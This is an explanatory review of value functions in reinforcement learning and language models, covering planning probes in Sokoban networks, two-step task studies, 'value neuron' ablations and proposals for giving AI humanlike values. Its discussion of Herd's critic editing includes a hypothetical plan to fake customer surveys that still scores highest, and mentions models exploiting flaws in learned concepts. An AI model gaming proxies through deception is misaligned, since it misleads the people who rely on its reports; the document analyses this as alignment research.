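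It is less clear how far these findings apply to other networks. The Sokoban network's activity is arranged in a grid that matches the board, which makes it easy to represent a route square by square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

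### A plan is not a value

A network can represent a route without representing how good the route is. Bush and colleagues think their network evaluates its plans, because it drops routes that don't work and sometimes changes which box it will push to which target. Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search, in which an agent creates several plans, predicts how each will turn out and chooses the one with the highest value. They think their network probably does not do this, but their confidence is low.

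A probe that used activity from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the value output of the network's critic, depending on the layer. Probes that used one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked whether these single-square probes were detecting the values of different plans, but found no sign that they were.

The main probe may have succeeded by counting the squares on the planned route. The agent earns 1 point for each of the four boxes it places and another 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. Without discounting, a plan that finishes in 30 steps is worth 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, and a 40-step plan is worth 10. The length of the chosen route almost determines its value, so the network could estimate that value without comparing routes.

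The other Sokoban findings concern planned moves rather than the value output, so they do not show that the critic's estimate guides the plan. The network could improve a plan just by removing a blocked route, even if it never calculated that route's value.

They also don't show that the network would pass a revaluation test. It plans routes to targets because training always rewarded it for putting boxes there. If one target became harmful but looked the same, the network would probably keep planning routes to it until further training changed its weights. A better test would display the current worth of each target during training, then present new combinations of worth and distance. If the network chose well, researchers could alter its activity to make one target seem less valuable. A network that compares the values of its plans should then plan a route to another target.

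## Value estimates inside language models

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Many then train it with rewards, for example for solving maths problems, but they don't usually build a value function into the model they release. Researchers have looked for signs that such models estimate value anyway, first in their choices on the two-step task and later in their internal activity.

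### The text so far as a state

To treat a language model as an agent, we can take the text so far as its state and the next token as its action. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, write one step as

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ aₜ

where ⊕ means adding the token aₜ to the end of the text sₜ. The reward r comes when the answer is finished, and is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is

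V(sₜ) = E( r | sₜ )

which is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer if it continues from there. If a model finishes the same half-written solution 100 times and gets 70 right, the value of that half-written solution is about 0.7. A better model would get more right from the same text, so the value depends on the policy, as usual.

Part of a language model's environment is unusually simple, because when the model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. But it is still uncertain what the model will write later, how a user will reply and whether the answer will turn out to be right.

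### Training with and without a critic

*Beyond Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that developers often train language models with PPO. The language model is the actor, and the critic is typically a separate network that takes the same unfinished answer as input. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 before a line of algebra and 0.8 after it. The prediction error is +0.3, so training makes that line more probable. If the final answer is right and earns a reward of 1, the last error is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2.

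Developers often use a reward model when no program can check the answer. A reward model typically scores a finished answer, while a critic forecasts that score from an unfinished one. The released language model needs neither to write text.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic network. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original version of GRPO then divides these scores by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training makes a good first step in a wrong answer less probable, along with the mistake that followed it.

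The group's average is an estimate of the question's value, but GRPO discards it after the update. In Fox and Loewenstein's terms, this learner has only a temporary critic. Developers who train a language model with GRPO therefore don't build in a lasting estimate of value, though the model may still contain one.

### Language models on the two-step task

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the two-step task to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as a written story in which the player takes a spaceship to one of two planets and trades with an alien for treasure or junk. The transitions kept their usual probabilities. A program wrote out each trial and added GPT-3's choice and the result to the text, so GPT-3 could learn from earlier trials without any change to its weights.

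In 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its first choice after a rare transition led to treasure (p < 0.001), and more likely to repeat it after a rare transition led to junk (p = 0.01). A planner does the same, so Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 took a model-based approach. But GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three puzzles in a well-known test of deliberate thinking, so they were cautious about how much it deliberates in general.

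*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave seven psychological tasks to 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA 2. It scaled the scores so that a random player would get 0 and the average person would get 1. The commercial models that could do the two-step task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was significantly more so. Larger models tended to be more model-based, as did models prompted to "take a step back" and consider general principles before answering.

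Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Some recent work uses language models to study how people do the task. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated human choices with a language model, looked for signs of strategy in its internal activity, and used these signs to revise the standard mixture of model-based and model-free learning. The revised version predicted held-out human choices better than the standard one. We may learn something about people from this, but it doesn't show how a language model would choose for itself.

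### What a model may have read about the task

For years before developers trained these models, psychologists had been publishing articles that explain the rules of the two-step task and describe what planners do after rare transitions. A language model might have learned from these articles that a sensible player switches after a win that follows a rare transition, and then switched without calculating anything.

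Binz and Schulz raised this problem for other tests in their study, which used short written puzzles from famous experiments. GPT-3 solved a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, but failed when they listed the same cards in a different order. They preferred tasks like the two-step task partly because a program generates each trial, so GPT-3 could not have read the exact sequence before. But a model could still remember the rule, even if it can't remember the answers to a new sequence of trials.

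*Reward Is Enough* (2025) offers a related argument against memorisation. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained networks on simple choice tasks and tested them on new ones in which the opposite options were best. The networks still improved as they saw more results, even with their weights frozen, so they can't have just memorised which options were best in training. They may still have learned a general procedure, such as one of the simple rules Akam and colleagues describe.

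Reversing the story's familiar rule would be a better test. Suppose spaceship X usually flies to planet Y, and spaceship Y to planet X. If spaceship X reaches planet Y and finds treasure, a planner should take spaceship X again, because the transition was common. A model that relied on the usual version of the story would treat the transition as rare and switch to spaceship Y.

### Decoding, use and motive

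Researchers have also looked for value inside language models, and their results can support three different claims. The first is that a probe can decode value from the network's activity. The second is that the network uses this estimate, so changing the estimate changes what the network writes in the expected way. The third and most ambitious is that the estimate works as a motive, meaning that the network chooses actions because it expects them to lead to more value, and would choose differently if it expected otherwise.

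A system can use an estimate without trying to raise it. A weather forecaster can estimate the chance of rain and use it to write a forecast without wanting it to rain. Similarly, a language model might estimate that it has a 30% chance of solving a problem and use this estimate to write "I'm not sure", without trying to raise it.

### Prediction errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B. At each token, each of the model's 80 layers produces a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

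Llama played a simplified two-step task. It first chose left or right, which led to a state called Apple or Orange but earned nothing. It then chose left or right again and earned a reward. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each game. It did better than chance and often learned the best policy, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters performed at about chance.

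A model-free learner that credits earlier choices with later rewards fitted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate reward (scores of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A rule that repeated past choices fitted much worse, at 5,745. Llama therefore seems to have taken later rewards into account. But every transition was certain, so there were no rare transitions that could distinguish a model-free learner from a planner, and Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama's choices with a planner's.

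They then searched for a feature that rose and fell with the fitted learner's prediction errors. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variation with the errors. The correlation is partly luck, since this was the best of many features, but changing the feature also affected behaviour. When the researchers switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like the fitted learner's. Forcing it to a negative value also weakened the signs of values and prediction errors in later activity. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make the choices less like the learner's, but Llama may have hardly used that feature in this task, which would make it a weak control.

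In a second task, Llama read the moves of artificial agents learning to cross a grid of 25 squares and predicted what each agent would do next. It predicted the same moves better when the text gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was not just copying a familiar sequence. Switching off four features in Llama that closely matched the agents' prediction errors made its predictions significantly worse.

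The third task had no rewards. Llama read a long random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Its features matched a successor representation (maximum correlation 0.62) better than they matched a simple table of transitions (0.49). Switching off one feature that resembled the prediction error for learning a successor representation lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was about 25%, because most points had about four neighbours.

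These experiments are fairly good evidence that Llama uses something like prediction errors to learn from the text it is given. Its weights were frozen while it learned, as in Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with temporal-difference learning is imperfect. They have not worked out how Llama calculates these features, and their autoencoders apply only to the tasks used to train them. They also told Llama to maximise reward, so its choices do not show that it would seek reward without that instruction.

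### Why a policy might contain values

Demircan and colleagues studied learning within a game, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for estimates of success in models solving maths problems. They start from an equation for an ideal agent that balances high reward against keeping its choices varied:

log π(a|s) = ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) / τ

Here τ (tau) sets how random the choices are. An action's probability depends on the difference between the action's value and the state's overall value, so a good policy must contain some information about value.

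But the policy need not contain V itself. If τ is 1 and two actions are worth 10 and 9, the agent chooses the better one about 73% of the time. It does the same if they are worth 1 and 0, although its prospects are much worse. A policy can therefore rank actions correctly without representing how well things are going overall. Xu and colleagues present the equation as a reason to look for value estimates, not as proof that they exist.

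### The value probe

Xu and colleagues had a model answer many questions and recorded its activity in one layer as it wrote. Their probe maps this activity to a single number through 1,024 hidden units. They trained it with temporal-difference learning. If the probe's output is 0.4 at one token and 0.7 at the next, training reduces the difference. At the end of the answer, training moves the last output toward 1 if the answer is right and toward 0 if it is wrong. The discount factor is 0.99999, so the output in effect estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.

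The researchers trained the probe with temporal-difference learning, so the probe's success doesn't show that the language model learned this way. The probe is also much larger than the simplest ones used on the Sokoban network, so it could calculate part of the estimate itself from other information, such as how difficult the question looks.

To find out how many inputs the probe needs, Xu and colleagues added up the sizes of the weights leading from each input to the hidden units and removed the inputs with the smallest totals. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe performed about as well with less than 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", although each is one position in the list of numbers that a layer produces. A few positions are enough for this probe, but others may contain the same information.

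The probe's score is the chance that it gives a higher value to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. Applied before the model wrote anything, the probe averaged 0.67 across four other models and two sets of questions, using the best number of inputs in each case. Asking the models how confident they were scored 0.52, but question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, length predicted success better than the probe on both sets of questions. Early in a network, the probe may therefore be detecting simple signs of difficulty. Applied at the end of the answer, it mostly scored above 0.8.

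Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these positions. Xu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of training with rewards. When they kept only the top 1% of positions in each version, about 44% of the original model's were also kept in each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Learning to predict text may therefore be enough to produce an estimate of success. But the overlap could also occur because the same few positions carry large numbers before and after training, whatever they represent.

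### "Dopamine neurons"

A second probe predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer. At each paragraph break, the researchers had the model finish the answer several times and recorded the share that were correct. If 3 out of 10 were correct before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 after it, the prediction error is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. They trained the probe on these errors and pruned it in the same way. A small share of the inputs was again enough to predict the errors, and the researchers call these inputs "dopamine neurons".

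This evidence is weaker. The probe's correlation with the true errors in one model averaged only 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. They also show a single position in layer 5 whose activity peaks when the model finds a key step and drops when it makes a mistake. These are selected examples, but the position behaved similarly on another set of maths problems.

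When the researchers generated four possible next paragraphs and always kept the one the probe rated highest, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The models' internal activity must therefore contain information about which steps help. But the researchers' program used that information to choose, so the result doesn't show that the language models use it to choose on their own.

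Unlike dopamine in animals, these positions have no known role in learning, and the model's weights do not change while it generates text. Xu and colleagues say their names for both kinds of "neuron" are analogies and do not imply a biological match.

### Removing the "value neurons"

To test whether a model needs its "value neurons", the researchers set the top 1% in one layer to zero and gave the model maths problems. They did this separately for four layers of the reward-trained model with 7 billion parameters, which normally solved 75.2% of the problems. For comparison, they also zeroed 1% of neurons chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of their weights, or by Wanda, a standard method for ranking parts of a network by importance.

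| Layer changed | "Value neurons" | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Removing the "value neurons" in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on easier maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

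The model needs these positions to reason, but it may need them for something other than estimating value. A model that lost its estimate of success might be overconfident or persist with a bad approach. When the researchers changed layer 5, however, the model failed almost every problem, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a value estimate.

The damage may also impair reasoning more than recall simply because reasoning takes more steps. If it spoils one step in 50, a one-step answer would escape damage 98% of the time, but a 35-step solution would do so only 49% of the time (0.98³⁵). This difference would appear even if the damaged positions had nothing to do with reward.

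Xu and colleagues describe the removal results as preliminary and identify two possible problems. A probe trained on a different set of answers might select different positions, and the selected positions may overlap with those with unusually large activations. Setting such a large activation to zero could disrupt everything that depends on it. Random removal is a poor control for this because it would usually miss these positions. If a layer had five of them, a random 1% of positions would include at least one only about 5% of the time.

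Xu and colleagues therefore also removed positions and weights that earlier studies had identified as unusually large or influential. In layer 2, this lowered accuracy on the main set of maths problems to 65.8% at worst, while removing the "value neurons" lowered it to 37.0%. So large activations alone seem unlikely to explain the layer 2 result, but this check did not cover layer 5, where the damage was greatest. A test that set each position to its average instead of zero would remove the information with less disruption. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

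They also removed the 20% of positions in earlier layers of the larger model that the value probe relied on most. The "dopamine neuron" in layer 5 then peaked and dropped at different points, whereas removing a random 20% had little effect. The two kinds of "neuron" may therefore be connected, although this change too could be a result of general damage.

These experiments support the claim that a model's chance of success can be decoded. They give some evidence that the model uses the positions involved, but not that it uses them as an estimate of value. A better test would raise or lower the estimate instead of deleting it. If the model uses the estimate, lowering it should make the model more likely to express doubt about its answer or try another approach, without impairing its ability to do the maths.

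### Reward in an emoji maze

*How's it going reinforcement learning in language models* describes an experiment that comes closer to the question of motive. The researchers trained language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Reaching one type of emoji earned a reward, another brought a penalty and a third was neutral. The researchers extracted one pattern of model activity for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to a penalty. After training, these patterns pointed in opposite directions.

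Adding the patterns to the activity of models that had never seen the maze affected the sentiment of what they wrote, how confident they were, and how often they backtracked or refused a request. The patterns also tended to differ between right and wrong answers to maths and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. The effects remained when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji. These results suggest that training with rewards uses a representation the models already had of how well things are going for their goals.

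This is evidence that a broad good-or-bad signal can influence behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models choose actions in order to raise the signal. A person in a good mood also writes more cheerfully, but not necessarily to improve their mood. One of the researchers told a reader that he did not think the models "liked" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the team had not studied this rigorously.

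### A revaluation test for language models

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, every right answer earns a reward of 1, so the chance of being right always equals the expected reward. A revaluation test could distinguish the two. Suppose a language model plays a game in which going left brings an algebra problem and going right brings a spelling problem. It solves 60% of the algebra problems and 90% of the spelling problems. After learning the game, it receives some algebra problems without going left first, and they now earn fewer points.

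| | Left (algebra) | Right (spelling) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Points for a right answer, before the change | 10 | 2 |
| Expected points, before the change | 6 | 1.8 |
| Points for a right answer, after the change | 1 | 2 |
| Expected points, after the change | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The experimenter then offers the choice again without mentioning points. If the "value neurons" represent the chance of success, a probe should still read 0.6 for algebra. If they represent expected reward, the reading should fall to a tenth of what it was. A model that chooses correctly the first time must have used the new points, but it could have done so by attending to the earlier text, without using the activity that the probe detects.

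The experimenter could therefore raise the estimate for algebra back to its old level inside the network without changing the text. If the estimate works as a motive, the model should go left again, and should still look for algebra when the two options have new names. It should also solve problems as well as before and report the current points correctly, which would show that the change had not simply impaired the model or given it wrong information about the points. If the model only became more confident about algebra and still went right, it would be using the estimate for something other than choosing.

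This version tests what the model learns from the text it is given. To test what training has stored in its weights, the experimenter could teach it the game through reinforcement learning, change the points in a separate round of training on algebra alone, and then offer the choice in a new conversation. The model might still go left, like the actor in the two-room example.

None of these studies ran such a test. Demircan and colleagues came closest. They changed the rewards or transitions partway through some games and saw Llama's prediction-error feature respond. But Llama kept making both choices and seeing their results after the change, so a learner with only stored values could also have adapted.

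## Arguments about giving machines humanlike values through a value function

In everyday language, people's values are the things they care about, such as freedom, friendship and good food. In reinforcement learning, value is a forecast of reward. Several researchers have argued that the two are closely related, because people come to care about whatever their brains have learned to expect reward from. If so, a machine with the right kind of value function might come to care about the same things people do. This would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

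But a machine's value function can work quite differently from ours, and even one that works like ours may not value what we value. When MuZero plays chess, its value function predicts only how the game will end. An engineer could also build a robot that learns from prediction errors and values electricity more when its battery is low. The robot might pass every revaluation test that a rat passes and still value nothing except keeping its battery charged.

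### Emotions as a value function

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed emotions in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the machine learning equivalent of emotions would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

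He expected value functions to make training more efficient. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a language model could likewise learn that its approach to a maths problem is unpromising before anyone grades its final answer.

Sutskever was tentative about the comparison. He thought that a model might pick up something like emotions from its training text, and that a model without a value function can do anything that a model with one can, only more slowly. His argument therefore supports giving machines a value function, but not any particular values.

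The medical case is also weak evidence, since Sutskever described it from memory and the damage may have impaired other abilities needed for making decisions. He suggested that evolution hard-coded the way emotions influence our value function. A hard-coded signal that something is good or bad right now is closer to reward than to value, and a man who had lost only that signal should still have had his stored values to help him choose socks. If the case is as Sutskever remembered it, emotions probably also help people use the values they have already learned.

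### Concepts with feelings attached

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) had already linked feelings to the value function. Sotala wanted a definition of human values for machines that would learn what people care about and act on it. Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives a higher number to the option a person prefers. Sotala thinks this leaves out too much. In one test, children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A utility function based on their choices would imply that they prefer two treats to five.

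A utility function also doesn't explain how people apply their values to new situations. American law once held that landowners owned everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The decision makes sense if we know why people want to own land, because planes passing overhead hardly interfere with most of what they want it for. A bare preference for owning everything above one's land wouldn't explain the decision.

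Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which we have received rewards, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. The feelings attached to them form at least part of the brain's value function. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any event where a friend might suggest one. The bad feeling spreads backward from the snake to the zoo to the event, much as value does in temporal-difference learning. Feelings can also depend on bodily needs, as they seem to in the salt-deprived rats.

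To use this definition, a machine would learn what a person finds rewarding, work out which concepts the person has come to feel good or bad about, and predict how they would judge a new situation. It would judge its own plans in the same way, so it would not alter someone's brain to make them easier to please unless they would approve of the change under their present values. Such a machine needs an accurate description of a person's value function, but its own value function need not work like a person's.

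The definition has several weaknesses, some of which Sotala points out himself. People can want something without liking it, and the reverse. Sotala concentrates on liking because it seems closer to what matters to us, but a value function guides choice, which is closer to wanting. He also accepts that his account does not fully explain why people act against their deeper desires and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

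It is also unclear how people could go on valuing something for its own sake. A temporal-difference learner would gradually lower the value of a concept that stopped leading to reward. A value that lasts for decades would need a continuing source of reward, such as other people's approval, or some protection against unlearning.

### Reading and editing a critic

Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, starts from evidence that parts of the brain work like an actor and a critic. He makes the bolder proposal that the same critic evaluates everything people care about, including abstract ideas. When someone says they value freedom, for example, their concept of freedom would trigger dopamine release. The critic would rate possible outcomes whenever a person planned ahead and would gradually train the person's habits, so it would directly or indirectly control most of what they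 do.

If a machine had a critic like this, its developers could read and change what it valued. Herd imagines prompting the machine to think about human flourishing, then strengthening the connections to the critic from the concepts that become active.

Suppose the critic rates a plan by how strongly it activates the concepts of flourishing, with a weight of 1, and profit, with a weight of 5. The developers then raise the weight of flourishing to 10.

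| Plan | Activity for flourishing | Activity for profit | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a useful product | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Sell an addictive product | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Sell an addictive product and fake surveys of happy customers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 12.5 |

The edit makes the useful product score higher than the addictive one, but the plan with fake surveys still scores highest because it also activates the concept of flourishing. Editing the critic is therefore useful only if the machine's concepts respond to actual flourishing and not just to signs of it. Herd accepts that developers would still have to interpret the machine's concepts, decide what it should value, and deal with any later changes in its values.

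The evidence about brains is limited. As Herd acknowledges, the best of it comes from animals making short, easy predictions, such as that food will arrive three seconds after a light. People's brains respond similarly to money and to social approval, and monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a reward even when it can't change what they will get. These findings are consistent with a critic that evaluates abstract ideas, but they don't show that one exists. Some dopamine signals, including the action prediction errors in the tail of the mouse striatum, also seem to have little to do with value.

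Herd adds that four food pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten. What counts as good therefore depends on recent experience, and people may not be maximising any single quantity.

Whether editing a critic would change a machine's behaviour depends on the machine's design. MuZero uses learned values to evaluate the states where its search stops, so changing those values could change its next move. An actor trained by PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so an edit would have no effect without further training. Developers usually release language models without a critic. Researchers can decode an estimate of success from some of these models, but the estimate is not known to work as a motive.

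### The heroin objection

One reader of Herd's essay objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that this doesn't mean they prefer heroin. They argued that their avoidance of heroin is stored in the actor, which learned it from the critic's responses to other things throughout their life. Someone who studied only their reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that they valued heroin. On this view, some of what we value lies outside the critic.

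Herd replied that the critic is still involved in the refusal. Someone who thinks about taking heroin may also imagine withdrawal and a life of stealing to pay for the next dose, and the critic rates these outcomes as terrible. If the high is worth +10 and the life that follows is worth −50, the total is −40 and the person refuses. If the later consequences don't come to mind, the decision depends only on the +10. Herd agreed that the actor controls a lot of behaviour, but argued that it does what the critic has trained it to do, except when it misapplies that training in new situations.

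Part of the disagreement comes from confusing reward with value. Heroin's immediate effect is a reward, whereas a critic predicts reward, and it need not predict much from a drug the person has never tried. The objection shows that people don't always prefer what would reward them most, but it is less clear that their preferences come from something other than the critic.

A revaluation test would, in principle, help explain why people refuse heroin. Suppose people learned of a drug that felt like heroin but had no harmful effects. If they refuse heroin because they foresee the harm, many should be willing to try the new drug. If they still refused and could give no reason, the actor might be responsible. But they might also value being sober highly, which Herd could attribute to the critic, so their choices alone would not show whether the actor or the critic was responsible.

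Alex Turner had argued more generally, in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever processes led to the reward. Under this account, the agent need not end up wanting reward, or even having a concept of it. The Sokoban networks seem to fit this description, since they plan routes for boxes but show no clear sign of comparing plans by expected reward.

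Other agents do pursue reward in some sense. MuZero, for example, predicts reward and searches for actions that will bring more of it. Turner's argument is therefore best read as a warning against assuming that trained agents will seek reward, not as proof that they never will. His argument also implies that rewarding a machine for kind behaviour may not make it value kindness. Herd has a similar worry, which is partly why he would rather edit the critic than rely on rewarding behaviour.

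### Rewarding oneself by thinking

Another reader worried that a critic that can learn to value any idea might reward its owner just for thinking about something good, leaving the owner little reason to do anything else. Herd thinks experience prevents this. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be hungry by evening. If the daydream led the critic to predict a meal worth 10 and no meal came, the prediction error would be −10, so the critic would learn that daydreams don't bring food.

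This correction is less reliable for abstract values, because people have no signal like hunger to show them that thinking about freedom has not made them freer. Herd suggests that someone who loses their job after months of arguing about freedom online may come to value such arguments less. The other reader thought that people need a stronger connection to basic needs and social motives. They added that even social motives can go wrong, as when members of a cult keep rewarding one another with approval.

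### Innate drives

Editing a critic may also have no lasting effect if the machine keeps learning. If helping people brings no reward and leads to nothing else of value, prediction errors will gradually lower whatever value the developers assigned to helping. A learner's long-run values therefore depend on what it finds rewarding.

In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes explains where human rewards come from. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and striatum, and starts with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution set up, some of which send reward signals to the learning subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same division and compares the steering subsystem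 to rules that evolution wrote by hand.

The steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, because genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent them. Mice, for example, run away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reaction using the visual cortex, whose neurons learn what to represent during the animal's life. The brainstem therefore needs its own simple bird detector. The problem is harder for an innate drive behind compassion, which would need some indirect way of detecting that another person was suffering.

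Whole-brain cell maps give the division some support. Deep areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. We would expect this if evolution had built many specialised circuits in the deep areas and a more uniform learning system elsewhere. The maps do not show which circuits, if any, make people compassionate.

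Byrnes thinks that a machine could learn much as people do and still have radically different motives. It would probably need an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training, but not the drives behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. He points out that some sociopaths understand the world very well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Developers might instead give a machine a drive to increase a company's bank balance. To give it human social drives, researchers would first have to work out how those drives operate, and developers would then have to choose to include them. According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to build a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants either, though that might seem simpler.

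Byrnes and Herd largely agree about the brain, though they use different terms. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to an actor-critic learner that plans with an environment model and has a value function with several dimensions. The extra dimensions correspond to the specific predictions, such as an imminent salty taste, that he uses to explain the salt experiment. An engineer who copied only the general forecast of how good things will be would leave out these specific predictions.

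### Values learned from culture

In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, argued that once people have enough food and shelter, their innate rewards give them little guidance, and they rely instead on ideas about what they should do, which come mostly from their culture. In his account, the brain learns these ideas by predicting what people will say and do, and the ideas become associated with good or bad feelings.

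On this account, value can spread between ideas that have no logical connection. Suppose someone likes one of a political party's policies and often hears people mention it with a second policy. Their brain starts to represent the two as similar, so they come to like the second as well. If the first policy has a value of 8 and the brain treats the second as 75% similar, the second might acquire a value of about 6. Millidge thinks a lot of propaganda works this way.

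Language models also learn by predicting human text, so they should acquire many of the same concepts. Developers would then have to train a model to pursue those concepts and stop it from exploiting flaws in them. Millidge calls his account speculative and expects some of it to be wrong.

Byrnes disagreed about the innate drives. He argued that people who are neither hungry nor cold still want to impress their friends, and that this desire is no less basic than wanting to eat. He also doubted that words matter much, because people can value one meaning of a word but not another, and some find it hard to say what they value. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general. He accepted that people have an innate drive for status, but thought that culture determines how they satisfy it.

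By the end of their exchange, Millidge and Byrnes disagreed more about machines than about brains. Millidge expected advanced AI to be built around language models, which already contain human concepts. Byrnes expected it to depend more on reinforcement learning that continues while the system is in use. He said that if he shared Millidge's expectation, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus.

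Millidge's proposal has the advantage that language models clearly contain a lot of information about what people value. But having information about people's concern for fairness is different from being motivated by fairness, and a model can use that information to write a convincing villain as well as to act fairly. His proposal depends on training being able to turn the information into a motive that persists in new situations.

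### Values that depend on other values

A machine that serves people also needs to predict their preferences about things they have never encountered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin or seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is sure that the cousin does not want one in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this preference from the cousin's likely concern for their own health.

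He argues that most human values have this structure, in which we value one thing because of its effect on another. He expresses the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome in itself. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the expected value of a possible consequence xᵢ if o happens, minus its expected value if o does not happen.

Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She believes her chance of catching flu is 10% if she is vaccinated and 30% if she isn't. The impact of being vaccinated is 0.1 × (−10) − 0.3 × (−10) = +2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, being vaccinated has a total value of 1.5.

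A simple utility function records the 1.5 but not the reason for it. If flu died out, the impact would fall to 0 and the vaccination would be worth −0.5. A machine that had stored Miriam's reasons could work this out immediately, while one that had stored only the 1.5 would keep booking her appointments, in effect failing a revaluation test.

De Font-Reaulx sees a related mistake in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. After watching Miriam get vaccinated, the machine might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. It would then be mistaking value for reward, and could not infer that she wants to avoid flu.

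De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this structure, which is too strong. People can evaluate things by their consequences, but some of their behaviour may come from stored values or repetition. For example, people can dislike pretend violence even when they know nobody will be hurt. A machine that assumed every reaction had a good reason behind it would sometimes infer a reason that didn't exist. It would also need a way to handle people's false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is almost harmless.

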